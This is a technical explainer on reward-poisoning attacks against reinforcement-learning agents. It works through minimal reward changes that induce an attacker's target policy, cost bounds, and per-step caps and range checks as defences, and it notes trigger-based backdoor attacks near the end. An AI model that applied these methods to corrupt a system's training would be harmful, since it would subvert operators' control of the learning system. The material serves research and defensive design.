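|---|---|---|
| Room and action | any four numbers | all four |
| Room only | (x, x, y, y) | expert, reverse |
| Action only | (x, y, x, y) | stay in both, move in both |
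| Being in B, and moving | (0, m, b, b + m) | all four |

A designer who wants the expert's behaviour but not the target policy should choose the room-only class, because it rules out the target policy at any budget and still allows the expert's behaviour. The action-only class would be the worst choice, because it allows the target policy and rules out the expert's behaviour.

The room-only class also rules out moving in both rooms, so a designer could not later use a reward from it to make the agent patrol back and forth between A and B.

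An attacker who cannot induce one bad policy may still be able to induce a worse one. Under the true reward, the target policy has a value of 0 starting from A and 2 starting from B. The reverse policy has a value of 0 from both, and an attacker can induce it by making the reward higher in A than in B. An agent that starts in A then stays there, as it would under the target policy. If that is all the attacker wants, the narrow class of rewards gives no protection. The designer should therefore test every kind of behaviour that would do serious harm, and there may be many.

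When the wanted behaviour falls outside the class, the designer can specify it in a richer way. Miura uses several rewards, each with a minimum score. In the two rooms, the designer could require the agent to spend at least 40% of its time in each room. Staying in both and moving in both meet this requirement, but the expert's policy and its reverse do not. Some randomising policies also meet it, such as choosing each action half the time.

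Another option is to let the reward depend on past events, as reward machines do. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking of policies that reward machines can produce but Markov rewards can't. A reward of 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous action would favour staying in both states and moving in both states over the other two policies. An attacker who gained control of either kind of specification could also use the extra freedom.

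## How to find the smallest reward change that induces it

An attacker who can induce a policy usually has many rewards to choose from. Attackers who want to limit their effort or avoid detection will pick the reward closest to the true one. To find it, they project the true reward, which lies outside the target policy's feasible set, onto the nearest point in that set.

### The nearest reward in the two rooms

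The target policy's feasible set, worked out earlier, has two conditions:

$$\text{A-move} + \text{B-stay} \le 2\,\text{A-stay}, \qquad \text{A-stay} + \text{B-move} \le 2\,\text{B-stay}$$

The true reward (0, 0, 1, 0) meets the second condition and misses the first by 1, so the attacker only has to reach the boundary of the first. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so the attacker adds 1/3 to A-stay, subtracts 1/6 from each of A-move and B-stay, and leaves B-move unchanged. The result is (1/3, −1/6, 5/6, 0), at a distance of 1/√6, or about 0.41, from the true reward. The reward (1, 0, 1, 0) also induces the target policy, but it is at a distance of 1.

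This attack lowers the reward for staying in B, although the attacker wants the agent to stay there. It does so because the reward in B gives the agent a reason to leave A. After the attack, staying in B is still worth more than leaving it (5/3 versus 1/3).

At the nearest point, staying in A and leaving it are both worth 2/3, so the target policy only ties. Any step further inwards makes it strictly best, but there is no smallest step because half of any such step would also work. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* by requiring the target policy to be better by a fixed margin. In the two-room example, a margin of m raises the distance to (1 + m)/√6, which is about 0.45 for a margin of 0.1. Above a margin of 0.8, the second condition also starts to matter, and the distance grows faster.

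The nearest reward also depends on how the attacker measures the change:

| Measure of the change | A nearest reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the absolute changes | (1/2, 0, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Ordinary (Euclidean) distance | (1/3, −1/6, 5/6, 0) | 0.41 |
| Largest single change | (1/4, −1/4, 3/4, 0) | 0.25 |

An attacker who wants to minimize the total change puts all of it into one entry, while one who worries that a large change will stand out spreads it over several. Both cases assume no limit on the individual changes. Either goal also makes the attack predictable, so a defender may be able to work backwards from the altered reward.

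### Why single departures are enough

Rakhsha and colleagues write the general problem as follows. Let r̄ be the true reward and π† the target policy, and let π†{s; a} be the policy that takes action a in state s and otherwise agrees with the target. They call such a policy a neighbour. The attacker solves

$$\min_r \ \lVert r - \bar r \rVert_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi^\dagger) \ \ge\ \rho(\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}) + \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } s \text{ and every } a \ne \pi^\dagger(s)$$

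where ρ is a policy's score under r, ε is the margin, and p selects the measure of change: 1 for the sum, 2 for Euclidean distance and ∞ for the largest change. The scores are linear in r, so standard solvers can find the exact minimum.

The attacker wants the target policy to outperform every other policy, but the constraints only need to compare it with its neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With 100 states and 2 actions, that means comparing it with 100 policies instead of about 10³⁰.

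The shortcut is valid because, as explained earlier, if no single departure from the target raises the score, no combination of departures does either. The margin carries over because undoing a policy's departures one at a time, in the right order, never lowers its score. The last policy before the target is a neighbour, which scores at least ε below the target, so the original policy does too.

In the two-room example, the target's neighbours are the expert's policy and its reverse, which give the two conditions above. The third rival moves in both rooms. Adding the two conditions gives A-move + B-move ≤ A-stay + B-stay, which is the requirement that staying in both rooms scores at least as high as moving in both.

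### Bounds on the cost

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this problem always has a solution and bound its cost. They assume that the agent maximises its long-run average reward and that every policy keeps visiting every state. Their bounds use the quantity

$$\chi(s,a) = \left[\frac{\rho(\pi^\dagger\{s;a\}) - \rho(\pi^\dagger) + \varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\right]^+$$

computed with the true reward. Here μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s, and the superscript + replaces negative values with zero. The numerator is the lead that the attacker must remove. The neighbour takes the unwanted action only when it is in s, so a penalty on that action has to be larger if those visits are rare. Subtracting χ from every non-target action therefore solves the problem, which proves that a solution exists and gives the upper bound:

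$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\max_{s,a}\chi(s,a) \ \le\ \text{cost} \ \le\ \lVert \chi \rVert_p$$

The factor α is the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities of any two state-action pairs. It measures how much chance makes the effects of actions harder to distinguish.

In the original rooms, staying and moving never lead to the same place, so α is 0 and the lower bound is uninformative. The rooms also violate the assumption about visits, because an agent can stay in A forever. Suppose instead that on an average of one step in five, the agent ends up in a random room regardless of its action. Then α is 0.2. The target policy earns an average of 0.5 a step. The neighbouring policy that leaves A earns 0.9 and spends a tenth of its time in A, so χ is 0.4/0.1 = 4 without a margin. The bounds therefore put the size of the smallest reward change between 0.4 and 4. Measured by the largest change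 to any single reward, the minimum is 0.4, exactly the lower bound. Measured by the Euclidean norm, it is about 0.62. The upper bound is the size of the change in a crude attack that only penalises leaving A.

Rakhsha and colleagues also simulated attacks on an agent that moves left or right along a line of four states, where the attacker wants it always to move right. Reward attacks succeeded at every margin tested, though larger margins required larger changes to the rewards. Computing the optimal attack took about a hundredth of a second with four states and under a second with 100.

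Changing the transition probabilities instead of the rewards was harder. It became impossible at margins above 0.85, and it can never work when all rewards are equal, because every policy then earns the same return. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) extends the analysis to an attacker who can change both rewards and transition probabilities.

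### Poisoned datasets

Ma and colleagues study an agent that learns from a fixed dataset of states, actions, rewards and next states. The agent averages the recorded rewards for each state-action pair, estimates the transitions from the same data, and plans with these estimates. The attacker may change only the recorded rewards, but can induce any deterministic policy if every state-action pair appears at least once.

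The attacker shifts an average by altering the records behind it, so a given shift takes more total change when there are more records. Suppose the dataset for the two rooms has 100 records of staying in A and only 10 of leaving it. Raising the average for A-stay by 0.5 takes a total change of 50, while lowering the average for A-move by 1 has the same effect and takes a total change of 10. An attacker who minimises the total change will therefore tend to target actions with few records. Ma and colleagues note that minimising this total produces sparse attacks, which alter only a few records and can be harder to detect.

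They also bound the cost for discounted rewards. Let Δ be the largest amount by which the target's action falls short of the best alternative in any state, measured by the original optimal action values, plus the margin. With T records in total and at least n of each pair,

$$\tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,\Delta\, n^{1/p} \ \le\ \text{cost} \ \le\ \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,\Delta\, T^{1/p}$$

These bounds apply directly to the original two rooms, unlike the average-reward bounds. Without a margin, Δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the largest single change must lie between 0.125 and 0.375. Its true minimum is 0.25. An attacker can compute these bounds from the clean data before solving anything.

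In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid of cells to a goal. Entering an ordinary cell earned −1, entering a grey cell −10 and reaching the goal 2, and the agent then stayed at the goal for a reward of 0. The dataset held one record for every state-action pair. The attacker wanted the agent to take a different route, and the target policy kept the original optimal actions in states off that route. With a margin of 0.1, the attack succeeded with a reward change whose Euclidean norm was about 2.64. It mostly raised rewards along the wanted route and lowered them along the original one. A single change of 2.139 at the goal accounts for about two thirds of the squared norm.

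Ma and colleagues call the total small compared with the original rewards, whose Euclidean norm is 21.61. That comparison is weak evidence of stealth, since adding the same number to every reward changes the norm without affecting behaviour or how much the attack must alter the rewards. The alteration in the two-room attack is 41% of the norm of (0, 0, 1, 0), but only 2% of the norm of (10, 10, 11, 10), which is the same set of rewards with 10 added to each.

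### Incentives

The same calculation has also been used in settings without an adversary. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes) connects it to inverse optimisation, in which Ahuja and Orlin (2001) sought the smallest change to a problem's costs that would make a given solution optimal. *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) applied the idea to policy teaching, in which an interested party offers incentives to steer an agent towards a chosen policy. If the party knows the agent's reward, a linear program finds the smallest incentives that induce that policy.

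The party in this model has a limited budget and may not punish the agent. Its cost is the discounted total it expects to pay an agent that follows the target policy. This can differ greatly from the size of the change in the reward function. In the two rooms, offering slightly more than 0.5 a step for staying in A is enough. If the agent starts in A, the party pays a total of slightly more than the 1 that the agent gives up by not going to B. If the agent starts in B, it stays there and never collects the offer, so the party pays nothing.

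Zhang and Parkes attach incentives to states in their main model, which would rule out this target, but they note that the method also works for incentives on state-action pairs.

The problem is much harder when the party wants the best result for itself rather than a particular policy. Zhang and Parkes prove in their value-based paper that this version is NP-hard, by turning the knapsack problem into a teaching problem. The agent takes or leaves each item, and each item has a value to the party and a weight for which the party must compensate the agent. The party's budget is the knapsack's capacity. Zhang and Parkes's exact method took about 20 seconds with 16 states and 4 to 7 minutes with 20 states.

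### When the influencer doesn't know the reward

An influencer who has only watched the agent knows that its reward lies in the feasible set of its behaviour, and nothing more about it. Of the ambiguities described earlier, potential shaping does not affect the gaps between actions that the influencer has to overcome, so every shaped version of a reward is equally far from the target's feasible set. The distance does depend on the penalties, so an agent with the reward (0, 1, 1, 0) acts like the expert but takes twice as large a change to redirect, about 0.82.

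The worst problem is that the required change grows with the scale of the agent's reward. For an agent with the reward (0, 0, k, 0), the smallest change that induces the target policy is k/√6, so no fixed budget is enough for every k. Zhang and Parkes give the example of offering a car buyer a five-dollar discount, which has the right form but is far too small.

A bound on the size of the reward makes a safe offer possible. If the influencer knows that every entry lies between 0 and 1, it can offer 1.4 a step for staying in A and 0.75 for staying in B. Every agent whose reward is within that range and that behaves like the expert will adopt the target policy. However, the influencer gives an agent with the true reward that starts in A a total of 2.8, when slightly more than 1 would be enough.

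A cheaper approach is to make an offer and watch. Zhang and Parkes propose the following loop:

1. Guess a reward that fits all the behaviour seen so far.
2. Compute an incentive that would make the target policy strictly best if the guess were right, and offer it.
3. If the agent adopts the target policy, stop.
4. Otherwise, record that the agent's new policy is optimal for its unknown reward plus the known incentive. This adds linear constraints that exclude the guess. Return to the first step.

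Suppose the influencer in the two rooms guesses (0, 0, 0.5, 0) and offers 0.3 for staying in A. The agent still leaves, which shows that

$$\text{A-stay} + 0.3 \le \tfrac12(\text{A-move} + \text{B-stay})$$

The guess violates this condition, so the influencer discards it and raises the offer to 0.6. The agent now stays in both rooms. The influencer now knows that the penalty for staying in A lies between 0.3 and 0.6, although it still doesn't know the reward. Because it knows the size of the incentive, it can use it to gauge the scale of the agent's rewards, which it couldn't do from the agent's original behaviour.

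The influencer cannot avoid learning by raising the offer without limit. If the offer exceeds 2 a step, the agent leaves B to collect the payment in A, which is the wrong policy. That response would also add a constraint, this time an upper limit on how much the agent values staying in B.

Zhang and Parkes prove that the loop ends after finitely many rounds, either with a working incentive or with the conclusion that none exists within the budget and the required margin. The general guarantee is weak. Each failed guess rules out a small cube of rewards around it, and the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of states. A better rule is to guess the centroid of the remaining set. Any flat cut through the centroid of a convex set leaves at least 1/e of the volume, about 37%, on each side, so each failure removes at least that much. The number of rounds is then at most

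$$|S|\,\log_b \frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1-1/e}, \quad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}$$

for rewards that depend on the state, where |S| is the number of states and R_max bounds the size of each reward. Doubling R_max or halving the margin ε adds about 1.5 rounds per state. With ten states and a ratio R_max/δ of 20, the bound is about 65 rounds, compared with about 10¹³ for arbitrary guesses.

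Computing the exact centroid is impractical, but the average of random samples from the set is close enough. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions for this logarithmic convergence and a polynomial-time algorithm that achieves it with arbitrarily high probability. It also extends the method to partly observed behaviour and to targets that specify only some of the agent's actions.

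The volume argument has a gap, because a set can become so thin that it has almost no volume and still contain the true reward. Zhang, Chen and Parkes close this gap in their general framework by loosening each cut so that a small cube around the true parameters always remains in the set. They can then guarantee only the results that the party could achieve with twice the required robustness to changes in those parameters.

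In practice, the search is much shorter than the bounds suggest. In a simulated advertising network with up to 100 states, a heuristic that keeps both the guess and the altered reward far from the edges of their feasible sets needed about 10 rounds on average.

All of this assumes the agent responds honestly to each offer. An agent that looks ahead could turn down small incentives to get larger ones. Zhang and Parkes report that a simple teaching rule still succeeds if the agent is patient enough and the target is attainable within the budget. A patient agent wants the payments to continue, so it has a reason not to make the party give up.

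### Attacking an agent that is still learning

The smallest change to a reward function is often a poor choice against an agent that learns step by step. Under the projected reward (1/3, −1/6, 5/6, 0), the attacker has to add 1/3 every time the agent stays in A, even after the agent has learned the target policy. Lowering the reward for leaving A to slightly below −1 changes the reward function much more, but the attacker has to alter the reward only when the agent leaves A.

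Rakhsha and colleagues therefore add the constraint that rewards for the target's own actions stay the same. The solution is to subtract χ from the rewards for other actions. They assume that the learner's regret, its total shortfall from the best policy's reward, grows more slowly than the number of steps. Because of the margin, each departure from the target adds to this regret, so the share of steps with departures must shrink towards zero, and the attacker's average reward change per step shrinks with it. Their simulations with a standard learning algorithm are consistent with this. The attack that left the target's rewards alone made smaller changes per step over time, while the total change made by the projected attack kept growing in proportion to the number of steps.

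In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) drop the assumption that the attacker knows the true rewards and transitions. Their attacker faces a sequence of learners that take turns in the same unknown environment. It is penalized for every change it makes to a reward, and by a fixed amount for every step on which a learner departs from the target policy.

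Their attack, U2, has two phases. In the first, the attacker replaces every reward with the result of a fair coin flip. No action is then better than any other, but a learner that is guaranteed to do well in every environment has to keep trying them all in case one is better. Meanwhile, the attacker collects data on the real rewards and transitions. In the second phase, the attacker works out which environments fit those data and chooses penalties that would induce the target policy in every one of them.

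With full knowledge, and scores measured in occupancy shares, the smallest penalty on a non-target action is

$$\left[\,Q^{\pi^\dagger}(s,a) - V^{\pi^\dagger}(s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(s)}\,\right]^+$$

which is the action's advantage under the target policy plus an allowance for the margin. For leaving A, with equally likely starting rooms, this is 1 + 4ε; leaving B needs no penalty for any ε up to ½. Any larger penalties also work. An uncertain attacker can therefore err on the high side, which an influencer limited to positive incentives can't safely do. The excess costs something only on the steps when a learner departs from the target.

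The 2021 paper shows that, with suitable settings, U2 performs not much worse than the best attack with full knowledge. In the first phase, the attacker alters most rewards while the learners ignore the target, so the attack makes sense only if many learners come after this phase. The attack also requires every policy to visit every state with some probability, which holds in the two rooms only if the starting room is random.

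## What limits on size and range rule out

The attacks described so far could change a reward by any amount, but an operator can often prevent that. The operator can cap how far any single reward may move from its true value, or use a range check to reject any reward outside fixed bounds, such as 0 to 1. A cap can rule out a target policy by itself, but a range check of 0 to 1 does so only when the attacker also faces some other limit.

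### A cap on each change

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* considers an attacker who adds a number δ, between −Δ and Δ, to each reward as the agent learns. The agent uses Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of every action value. After each step, it moves one estimate towards the altered reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \delta + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

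Here s′ is the next state and α is a step size that shrinks over time. The attack counts as feasible if the agent's preferred actions differ from the target policy's on a finite expected number of steps.

If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, every estimate eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true optimal action value, however the attacker times the changes. This follows from comparing the agent with two imaginary learners that start with the same estimates and go through the same states and actions, but receive the true reward plus Δ and minus Δ respectively. The agent's altered reward lies between theirs at every step, so its estimates do too. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't stop Q-learning from converging, so both imaginary learners converge. An extra Δ at every step is worth Δ + γΔ + γ²Δ + …, or Δ/(1 − γ), so their estimates end up exactly that far above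 and below the true values.

If two action values are g apart, the attacker can reverse their order only by raising one and lowering the other by a total of at least g. This is impossible if 2Δ/(1 − γ) is less than g. With π\* for the optimal policy and π† for the target policy, the paper derives these thresholds:

$$\Delta_1 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\min_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - \max_{a\neq\pi^*(s)}Q^*(s,a)\Big]$$

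$$\Delta_2 = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\Big]$$

$$\Delta_3 = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,\max_s\Big[Q^*(s,\pi^*(s)) - Q^*(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\Big]$$

- If the cap is below Δ₁, the agent eventually learns the optimal policy despite the attack.
- If the cap is below Δ₂, the attacker can't enforce the target policy, although the agent may not settle on the optimal one either.
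- If the cap is above Δ₃, the attacker can enforce the target policy.

The optimal action is better than the next-best action by 0.5 in room A and by 1.5 in room B. The target policy of staying in both rooms differs from the optimal policy only in A. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are therefore both 0.125, and Δ₃ is 0.375.

Huang and Zhu (2019), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals*, had already found a lower limit on the size of fixed changes, which alter the reward for a given state and action in the same way every time. They work with costs instead of rewards, and call the altered costs that are too close to the true ones to produce the target policy the "robust region". In the two rooms, this region also extends 0.125 in every direction, measured by the largest single change. The later result adds that varying the changes over time doesn't help an attacker whose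 cap is below that limit.

### How loose the thresholds are

The thresholds don't establish whether an attack can succeed when the cap is between 0.125 and 0.375. For fixed changes to the reward, a linear program can determine this, because the agent learns the optimal policy for the altered reward. For the target policy, the smallest sufficient cap is 0.25, the minimum found earlier. If the altered rewards must also stay between 0 and 1, the smallest sufficient cap rises to ⅓, because the attacker can no longer lower the reward for leaving A and has to make larger changes to the rewards for staying.

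The table gives the same figures for every policy an attacker might prefer to the expert's. For each policy to be strictly best, the cap must be slightly above the smallest change for that policy.

| Policy the attacker wants | Δ₂ | Smallest fixed change | Smallest fixed change within 0 to 1 | Δ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in both (target) | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| Move in both | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 |
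| Stay in A, leave B (reverse) | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.125 |

Δ₃ is too high because it comes from one particular attack, and another attack needs smaller changes. The first attack raises the action values of all the target's actions by Δ/(1 + γ), lowers all the others by the same amount, and computes the rewards that produce these new values. At a cap of 0.375 in the two rooms, this gives the reward (0.375, −0.375, 1.125, −0.125). This attack raises the reward for staying in B, which makes leaving A more attractive, so the attacker has to make larger changes in A to compensate. The attack that needs the smallest changes lowers the reward for staying in B instead. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call Δ₃ the critical threshold, but in the two rooms it is sufficient but not necessary.

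Δ₂ is too low for a different reason. The true optimal value of staying in A is 0.5, and all of it comes from leaving for B one step later. An agent that has adopted the target policy never leaves, so it never collects that value. Suppose the attacker has made the agent prefer staying in both rooms from some step onwards. The agent's estimate for staying in A then settles at 2Δ or less, because the true reward is 0 and the attacker can add at most Δ. Its estimate for staying in B settles at 2(1 − Δ) or more. The estimate for leaving A is therefore eventually at least

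$$-\Delta + \tfrac12 \times 2(1-\Delta) = 1 - 2\Delta$$

If the cap is below 0.25, this exceeds 2Δ and the agent goes back to leaving A. So no attack with a cap that low can hold the agent to the target policy, even if the changes vary over time. An attacker with a cap between 0.125 and 0.25 might still disrupt learning for a while by inflating the estimate for staying in A, then lowering the estimate for leaving before the agent has corrected the first estimate.

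Whenever the true reward doesn't already favour the target policy, the ratio of Δ₃ to Δ₂ is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ). The ratio is 3 in the two rooms, 19 at a discount of 0.9 and 199 at a discount of 0.99, so the thresholds leave more undecided when the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

*Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* also reports simulations on a line of five states with a discount of 0.9. Each move costs 0.1, and reaching the goal at the right-hand end earns 1. The attacker wants the agent to push against the wall at the left-hand end and move right everywhere else. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are both 0.0069 and Δ₃ is 0.132, but under attacks capped at 0.1, the agent deviated from this target on only a small fraction of steps. This suggests that Δ₃ is too high there as well. The evidence isn't conclusive, because each run lasted only 100,000 steps and the agent used a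 constant step size of 0.9, which the theorems exclude.

A larger cap mainly made the attack faster. With a cap of 0.2, the fixed attack behind Δ₃ left the agent disagreeing with the target policy on about 9,430 of the 100,000 steps. This attack is slow because an agent that mostly moves right rarely reaches the left-hand end, where it has to learn the unwanted action. An adaptive attack, which chooses each change after looking at the agent's current estimates, can steer the agent there first. With a cap of 1, a hand-designed adaptive attack needed about 30 steps, and the best one found by a reinforcement learning algorithm needed 13. With a cap of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones.

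The paper proves that its adaptive attack can succeed in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of states. This requires a large enough cap, an environment such as a gridworld where no state is too hard to reach, and few states where the attacker cares what the agent does. A fixed attack can take exponentially long.

### Why a cap above one half gives no protection

If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker with any cap above ½ can induce any deterministic policy with a fixed change. The attacker sets the reward for every target action to ½ and the reward for every other action to slightly less than ½. Every true reward is within ½ of ½, so no change needs to be more than slightly above ½, which the cap allows. Like the earlier construction with rewards of 1 and 0, this works for any transitions and any discount factor, and the altered rewards stay between 0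 and 1.

The attacker doesn't need to know the true reward in advance, because it can replace each reward as it arrives. Δ₃ can be far larger than the cap the attacker needs. At a discount of 0.99, for example, an optimal action may be worth 100 and the target's action 0. Δ₃ is then 99.5, but a cap of 0.51 is enough.

No number smaller than ½ would work for every environment and target, because the last two rows of the table require ½ in the two rooms.

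A designer can make every unwanted policy equally hard to induce by setting the reward to 1 for each wanted action and 0 for all others. Under a fixed change smaller than 0.5, the wanted actions still earn more than 0.5 and the others less, so the wanted policy remains strictly best. In the two-room example, the designer would replace (0, 0, 1, 0) with (0, 1, 1, 0). The smallest change that induces the target policy would then double from 0.25 to 0.5.

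This is an extreme case of a defence that *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* recommends, designing rewards with a large gap between optimal and suboptimal actions. To use the extreme version, the designer has to know the right action in every state, and would then have little need for reinforcement learning. The guarantee up to ½ also covers only fixed changes. If the attacker can vary the changes, Δ₁ for this reward is (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.25 in the two rooms but only 0.005 at a discount of 0.99.

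Scaling up all the rewards also widens the gaps, but this helps the defender only if the attacker's cap stays the same in absolute terms. If the cap is a fixed fraction of the reward range, the attacker gains as much as the defender.

### When a range check helps

Since the attack with rewards of ½ keeps every reward between 0 and 1, a range check alone can't rule out any deterministic policy. But it can rule some out if the attacker controls the rewards in only some states.

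Huang and Zhu give a condition under which an attacker who controls only some states can induce a policy whatever the true rewards are. In the two rooms, controlling either room is enough if there is no range check. An attacker who controls only A can raise the reward for staying there above ½, which a check for values between 0 and 1 would accept. An attacker who controls only B has to make going there worse than staying in A for a reward of 0. Staying in B must then earn less than 0, and leaving it even less, as in (0, 0, −0.1, −0.3), so the range check would block this attack.

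A range check also helps against an attacker who wants to keep the total change to the rewards small over a long training run. Such an attacker leaves the rewards for the target's own actions unchanged and penalises only departures from them. In the two rooms, this means lowering the reward for leaving A to below −1, which a range check of 0 to 1 blocks. The attacker could still induce the target policy by changing rewards by slightly more than ⅓, as in the table, but the total change would keep growing for as long as training lasts.

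There is a general test for whether an attacker who only penalises departures can succeed. Let V† be the target policy's value under the true reward. It stays the same during the attack, because the attacker doesn't alter the rewards the target policy collects. If no reward may fall below 0, the worst the attacker can do to an unwanted action is to make it earn 0, so the target policy is inducible exactly when

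$$V^\dagger(s) > \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\dagger(s')] \quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every action the target avoids there}$$

where s′ is the state that the avoided action leads to. In the two rooms, V† is 0 in A and 2 in B, so the condition fails for leaving A, since 0 is less than ½ × 2. The attacker can take away the immediate reward for leaving A, but the agent still reaches B, where the target policy itself collects 1 at every step.

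Under the true reward (0, 0, 1, 0), the other two unwanted policies also fail this test, so only the expert's policy can be strictly best. But this protection depends on the exact rewards. If leaving B earned 0.1 instead of 0, an attacker could reduce the reward for staying in B to 0, and the agent would move back and forth between the rooms forever.

The protection also depends on the lower end of the permitted range. If the true rewards lie between 0 and 1, an attacker who can lower rewards to slightly below −γ/(1 − γ) can penalise every unwanted action enough to induce any deterministic policy. This threshold is −1 at a discount of 0.5, so leaving A in the two rooms is already the worst case. At a discount of 0.99 the threshold is −99, so a lower limit moderately below 0 could still block some targets. The operator gets the most protection by setting the lower limit to the smallest reward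 the environment gives.

### An impossibility result, and a way around it

*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar impossibility for training in episodes with a fixed number of steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker may change them only when the agent departs from the target policy. Under these conditions, no attack can succeed for at least one combination of environment and target policy, even if the attacker knows everything about the environment.

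Their counterexample has two states connected like the two rooms, but with different rewards and no discounting. Staying earns 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and leaving either state earns 1. An episode lasts two steps, and the attacker's target policy is to stay in the current state. Starting in A, the target policy earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. An agent that moves to B and then stays there earns at least 0.6, even if the attacker cuts the reward for moving to 0, because the second step follows the target policy and the attacker may not change its reward. The target policy therefore loses by at least 0.1. The 2026 test for linear MDPs from Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also classifies this case as impossible, with a best margin of −0.1.

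This theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean that a range check protects every environment. An operator who wants to rely on a range check has to examine the particular target policy.

This obstacle disappears if the rewards have no bounds. For that setting, Rangi and colleagues give an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the environment. The attacker estimates the average rewards as training proceeds but doesn't try to learn the transitions. To be safe, it assumes that an unwanted action leads to the best possible future and the target's action to the worst, and it sets the penalty high enough to outweigh the difference. Because the attacker applies these penalties only when the learner departs from the target's action, the total change grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of episodes. A range check would block such large penalties.

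An attacker who can override the agent's actions but not its rewards also fails in the two-state example. When the agent tries to leave A, the attacker can make it stay, but the agent then earns the same 0.5 it would earn under the target policy, so it has no reason to stop trying to leave.

Rangi and colleagues show that an attacker who can change both actions and rewards succeeds. Whenever the agent chooses an unwanted action, the attacker carries out the target's action instead and reports a reward of 0. In the two-state example, the agent's attempt to leave A now earns 0 followed by 0.25, compared with 0.5 for staying. The attempt no longer takes the agent to B, so the agent can't make up for the lost reward there. The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards or transitions, and every altered reward stays between 0 and 1.

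The attack works against any learner whose regret grows no faster than √T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each departure from the target policy increases the learner's regret by at least the smallest average reward of any target action. The number of departures, and with it the number of changes to rewards and actions, is therefore at most of order √T divided by that smallest reward. If the smallest reward is 0.01, the bound is a hundred times larger than if it is 1.

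The proof assumes every target action has an average reward above 0. In the original two-room example, staying in A earns exactly 0, so the attack would only make staying and trying to leave equally good.

An attack that must work against every such learner needs total corruption that grows at least as fast as √T. Rangi and colleagues cite BARBAR-RL, a learning algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C² when the total corruption is C. If C grows more slowly than √T, this regret grows more slowly than T, so the algorithm's average regret per episode approaches zero and it doesn't adopt the attacker's policy.

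Range checks have had a similar history with backdoor attacks, which train an agent to behave normally until it observes a chosen trigger and then to act as the attacker wants. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, observe that earlier attacks used rewards far outside the environment's natural limits and failed once those limits were enforced. Their own attacks respect the limits and change other parts of the training data. They report 100% success in multiple environments, with little effect on the agent's performance on its ordinary task. A range check protects only the reward channel, so the operator also has to make sure that the recorded observations and actions match what the agent saw and did.

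## How to test whether influence stays cheap over long training

Over long training, an attacker who penalises only departures from the target policy changes the rewards less in total than one who raises the rewards for the policy's actions, as explained earlier. For example, suppose that every episode in the two rooms starts in A and lasts two steps, without discounting. Under the true reward, staying in A twice earns 0, while moving to B and staying there earns 1. If the attacker raises the reward for staying in A to 0.6, the rewards change by 1.2 in every episode in which the agent follows the target policy, or by about 24,000 over 20,000 episodes. If the attacker instead lowers the reward for leaving A to −1.2 and the agent leaves in 500 of those episodes, the total change is 600.

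Some environments don't allow the cheaper approach.

### Regret and attackability

A learner's regret over T episodes is its total shortfall from the best policy:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^{*} - V^{\pi_t}\big)$$

Here V\* is the best policy's expected total reward in an episode, and π_t is the policy that the learner follows in episode t. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret, R_T/T, goes to zero. This guarantee applies to the rewards the learner receives, so an attacker who alters them also changes which policy the learner must approach.

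Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment and target policy attackable if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than T. The attack must do this with high probability in all sufficiently long runs. The learner has to match the target policy only in states that policy visits, so an agent that starts in A may do anything in B.

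Because an attack must succeed against "every no-regret learner", a single no-regret learner that resists is enough to prove "not attackable". An operator may be using a different learner, so the verdict doesn't guarantee that theirs would resist.

An attack's cost can grow with the number of options as well as with T. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) studies learners that choose a set of options each round, and also requires the cost to be polynomial in the number of options. Without that requirement, a cost of 2⁵⁰ × √T would count as low. The paper also finds that some environments are attackable only if the attacker knows them.

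### The test for one-step problems

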